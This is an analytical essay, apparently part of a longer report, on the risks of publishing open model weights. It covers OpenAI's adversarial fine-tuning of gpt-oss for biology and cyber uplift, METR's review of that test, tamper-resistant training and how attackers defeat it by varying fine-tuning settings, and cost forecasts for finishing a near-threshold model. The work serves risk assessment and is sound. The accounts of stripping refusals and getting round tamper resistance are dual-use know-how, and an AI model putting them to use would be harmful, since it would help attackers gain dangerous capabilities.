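|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile) | Above | One point above |
| Finding errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median) | Below | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below |

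The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but its lead was clear only on the unpublished protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit, ran four further tests. It found that, on average, the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on professional-level puzzles they had held back. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. Most of the trained model's failures came from mishandling its tools, wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An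 attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a system, but would risk detection on a live one.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High threshold in either field, even after this training. The company also found that other open models already came close to the fine-tuned version on most of the biology tests. That finding depended partly on timing, because DeepSeek R1 was the main comparison at first, and Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests.

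Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. This suggests that gpt-oss had little latent ability left for more RL to bring out, which makes sense because OpenAI had already trained it extensively with RL. A checkpoint from before that training might respond very differently to the same amount of RL.

The researchers looked for signs that missing biology data had held gpt-oss back. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in pretraining, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. They infer that further pretraining on biology might not give an attacker a quick gain. They didn't try this, and they list the omission among their test's possible shortcomings.

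### What the test left unsettled

OpenAI asked outside groups to review its method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI approve METR's public account. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17, while METR's table lists eight. The changes included more training data on faulty protocols and a clearer description of the imagined attacker.

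METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published criteria for High capability. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasons for choosing them. The missing criteria matter because the study's reassurance relies heavily on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but METR describes it as close to the threshold because it beat the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so much of that reassurance depended on one test. Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it in its assessment.

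METR's review was also narrow in scope. OpenAI wanted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The study also did not cover an actor with more money than the imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that version and pay nothing for the company's work. The estimate of completion cost for a published model should therefore account for the work that honest users are likely to contribute for free.

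Wallace and colleagues hoped other developers would use their approach. When Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed public disclosures in mid-2025, they found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their open models with the safeguards removed, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests. It is unclear whether any developer ran a test like OpenAI's before a release in 2026.

A repeat would be valuable because open models are now much stronger. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the October 15 release of a model that has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. By the compute formula, fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take about 53 H100-hours, or $105 at $2 an hour. The true cost would be higher, because models of this type use chips less efficiently and all 816 billion parameters still have to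 fit in memory. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) adds that its training software supported supervised fine-tuning and RL on the model from the day of release, which saves users some engineering.

Meta earlier judged the remaining risk of the closed Muse Spark acceptable for deployment in its Meta AI service. That judgment doesn't automatically apply to weights that anyone can retrain.

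### Training that resists fine-tuning

A developer could try to raise the completion cost before release. Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for attacks by simulating them. In the best-known method, TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, each round works roughly as follows:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy briefly on the dangerous subject.
2. Measure how much of the safeguard has survived.
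3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, while preserving the model's other abilities.

In symbols, the training minimizes

average over attacks *a* of L_safeguard(a(θ)) + λ × L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and a(θ) for the weights after attack *a*. L_safeguard is high when the attack has succeeded, L_retain is high when the model has lost useful abilities, and λ sets the balance. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Another method from 2024, RepNoise, trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text resembles random noise, which is meant to leave fine-tuning with little to recover.

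Later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested both methods and found them much weaker than the original results suggested. Dombrowski and colleagues recount that small changes to the fine-tuning settings could remove the safeguards. The defender can train against only a limited set of attacks, so the attacker can try others until one works. If each new setting has a 10% chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, and at a few hundred dollars per attempt, the cost is hardly an obstacle.

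In 2025 and 2026, data filtering and some newer unlearning methods held up better, but mostly on small models. Until a method survives well-funded attacks on a large model, a developer has little basis for assuming it can resist attacks more expensive than those it has already withstood.

### What a release adds to the models already available

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) made this the central idea of its 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them then, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks and be ready to act.

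The fairest way to compare near-threshold models is by how much more work each would need to cross the threshold. A rival open model may score lower today but need less work to get there, in which case the new release adds little risk. Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with open models that had received no such training, which probably overstated how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than its rivals. The comparison with o3 could understate the danger of gpt-oss, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users and withdraw the model, so an attacker can't count on access to its full capabilities.

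A serious weakness of testing only for marginal risk, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, is that small increases add up across releases. If ten successive releases each raise the best open model's score by two points, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet the total is 20 points. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit on the danger it will accept, whatever others have published.

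*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that the most capable open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. It cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, releasing the weights of a year-old closed model would add little to the cyber capabilities already available in open models. Releasing a frontier model could give attackers new capabilities months before they would otherwise have them.

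US policy is more lenient toward open releases than closed ones. In August 2026, the White House gave leading AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models made by US companies. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) says that submission is voluntary and covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. Open models might face review later if their abilities jump. The exemption is defensible while open models trail the frontier, but a review after publication comes too late to stop anyone from downloading the weights.

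China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have brought Chinese companies users, investment and talent, and they put pressure on American rivals' prices. But Chinese policy gives equal weight to security and development, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. He considers it entirely possible that cyber threats to China's own interests will lead to tighter control.

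### The case for publishing everything

Supporters of open weights point out that people can adapt the models without a company's permission, run them on their own computers and keep their data private. Lehane argues these freedoms are especially useful in cybersecurity and where customers must keep data within a country. He thinks most open models compete on cost, control and speed, so safety rules for frontier models should not become "open-weights policy by another name". OpenAI makes a similar case for gpt-oss in health care. The model nearly matched o3 on a test of realistic health conversations, and the company thinks open models could matter most where privacy or cost keeps people from using a commercial service.

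Competition with China is another argument for releasing weights. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI and calls for a legal safe harbor for such models. Hedlin argues that the United States will lose this market unless it makes safer open models a national priority. On this view, an American developer that holds back its weights mostly sends users to a Chinese model and does little to improve safety.

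Researchers also have reason to want intermediate checkpoints published along with the finished model. Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, includes models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each. All the models were trained on the same text in the same order, so a researcher can find out exactly what a model had seen before it memorized a passage or gained an ability. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo's checkpoints along with its training data and code. Sun and Dredze, for example, could not have run their fine-tuning experiments with only the finished model.

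These examples support publishing checkpoints of models far below any dangerous threshold. They don't show that researchers need to download a near-threshold checkpoint, because a developer could let them run experiments on its own systems. Outside researchers would object that the developer could then choose who gets access and which questions they may study.

### Choosing what to release

The developer can choose among several forms of release:

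| Form of release | Benefit | Risk for a near-threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| Final model only | Useful at once | Includes all the post-training the developer has paid for |
| Base model | Easier to adapt and study | No refusals, but an attacker has to pay for post-training |
| All checkpoints | Shows how abilities develop | Gives attackers a choice of starting points |
| Early checkpoints only | Supports much of the same research | Most of the pretraining still to pay for |
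| Weights for approved groups | Independent research | One leak makes the release public |
| Access through a service | Wide use, with monitoring | Little chance for users to retrain the model freely |
| No release | None for outsiders | Theft remains possible |

Withholding the base model prevents less misuse than it might appear to, because an attacker can remove refusals from the final model with very little training. If the dangerous ability depends on a large RL run, the base model may be safer to publish than the final model. An attacker would then have to repeat the RL, unless another company had already done it and published the resulting model.

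Late checkpoints need more care than early ones, especially if the developer saved them before lowering the learning rate. For the stopped 500-billion-parameter model, the developer could publish checkpoints from the first 10 trillion tokens and hold back the rest. Completing the planned pretraining from the 10-trillion-token checkpoint would take about four times as much compute as completing it from where the run stopped. Before publishing the early checkpoints, the developer should fine-tune them to check whether they can reach the dangerous capability with much less compute than that.

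Restricted release works only as long as every recipient protects the file. If 20 laboratories each have a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week.

A developer can also release in stages, offering the model as a service first and publishing the weights later. This gives it time to see how people misuse the model and how fast rivals catch up. Meta's recent releases followed a similar order, though its reasons may have been different. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September 2026 without saying whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Six weeks later, it published the weights of the previous version, 1.2.

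### Forecasting the cost after release

Suppose the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model finds in testing that a large post-training run, costing about $1.4 million, would take the model over a dangerous threshold. The table shows how that cost would fall if better methods made the run r times cheaper each year.

| Years after release | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
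| 1 | $933,000 | $700,000 | $467,000 |
| 2 | $622,000 | $350,000 | $156,000 |
| 3 | $415,000 | $175,000 | $52,000 |

Three years after release, a project that only a well-funded group could afford on release day costs about as much as a new car if r = 3, and eight times that if r = 1.5.

Scher and colleagues cite the threefold rate for training a new model to a given level of ability, and it may not apply to finishing the training of an old one. The table's figures also depend on chip prices staying constant, better methods working on the old weights, and the first attempt succeeding.

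Data and labor may not get cheaper at the same rate. If they add a constant $300,000, as in the earlier estimate, the total after three years is $352,000 at r = 3 and $475,000 at r = 2. The rate then matters much less, and the developer should focus more on whether someone might publish the missing dataset. If someone published it and AI agents could run the training, the total at r = 3 would fall toward $52,000.

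The developer also has to consider when an equally dangerous model will be available anyway. Suppose it is most worried about groups that already have the data and skill and can spend $1 million on computing. Suppose it also expects another open model with the same completion cost in 12 months. At r = 3, the cost falls below $1 million after about four months. If the developer releases the weights now, these groups would have roughly eight months in which this is the only model they could afford to finish. At r = 2, that period is about six months, and at r = 1.5 it is about two.

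At r = 3, delaying the release by four months would barely shorten the period of exposure, because the cost of finishing the model falls whether or not the weights are public. An eight-month delay would halve the period, and a 12-month delay would eliminate it. On these figures, the developer should offer the model as a service for a year and then decide again, using new fine-tuning tests and a new comparison with other open models. Groups with more than $1.4 million could finish the model on release day, so for them the year's wait removes 12 months of exposure at any of the three rates.

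The forecast of a rival model can also be wrong. If the rival developer is waiting too, the 12 months may pass without an equivalent release. Publishing would then add as much risk as it would have at the start, and completing the model would cost less. If the finished model could help someone cause a pandemic, the checkpoint's developer would have good reason to keep the weights private even after a rival published something similar, because a second model gives attackers another chance if they fail with the first.
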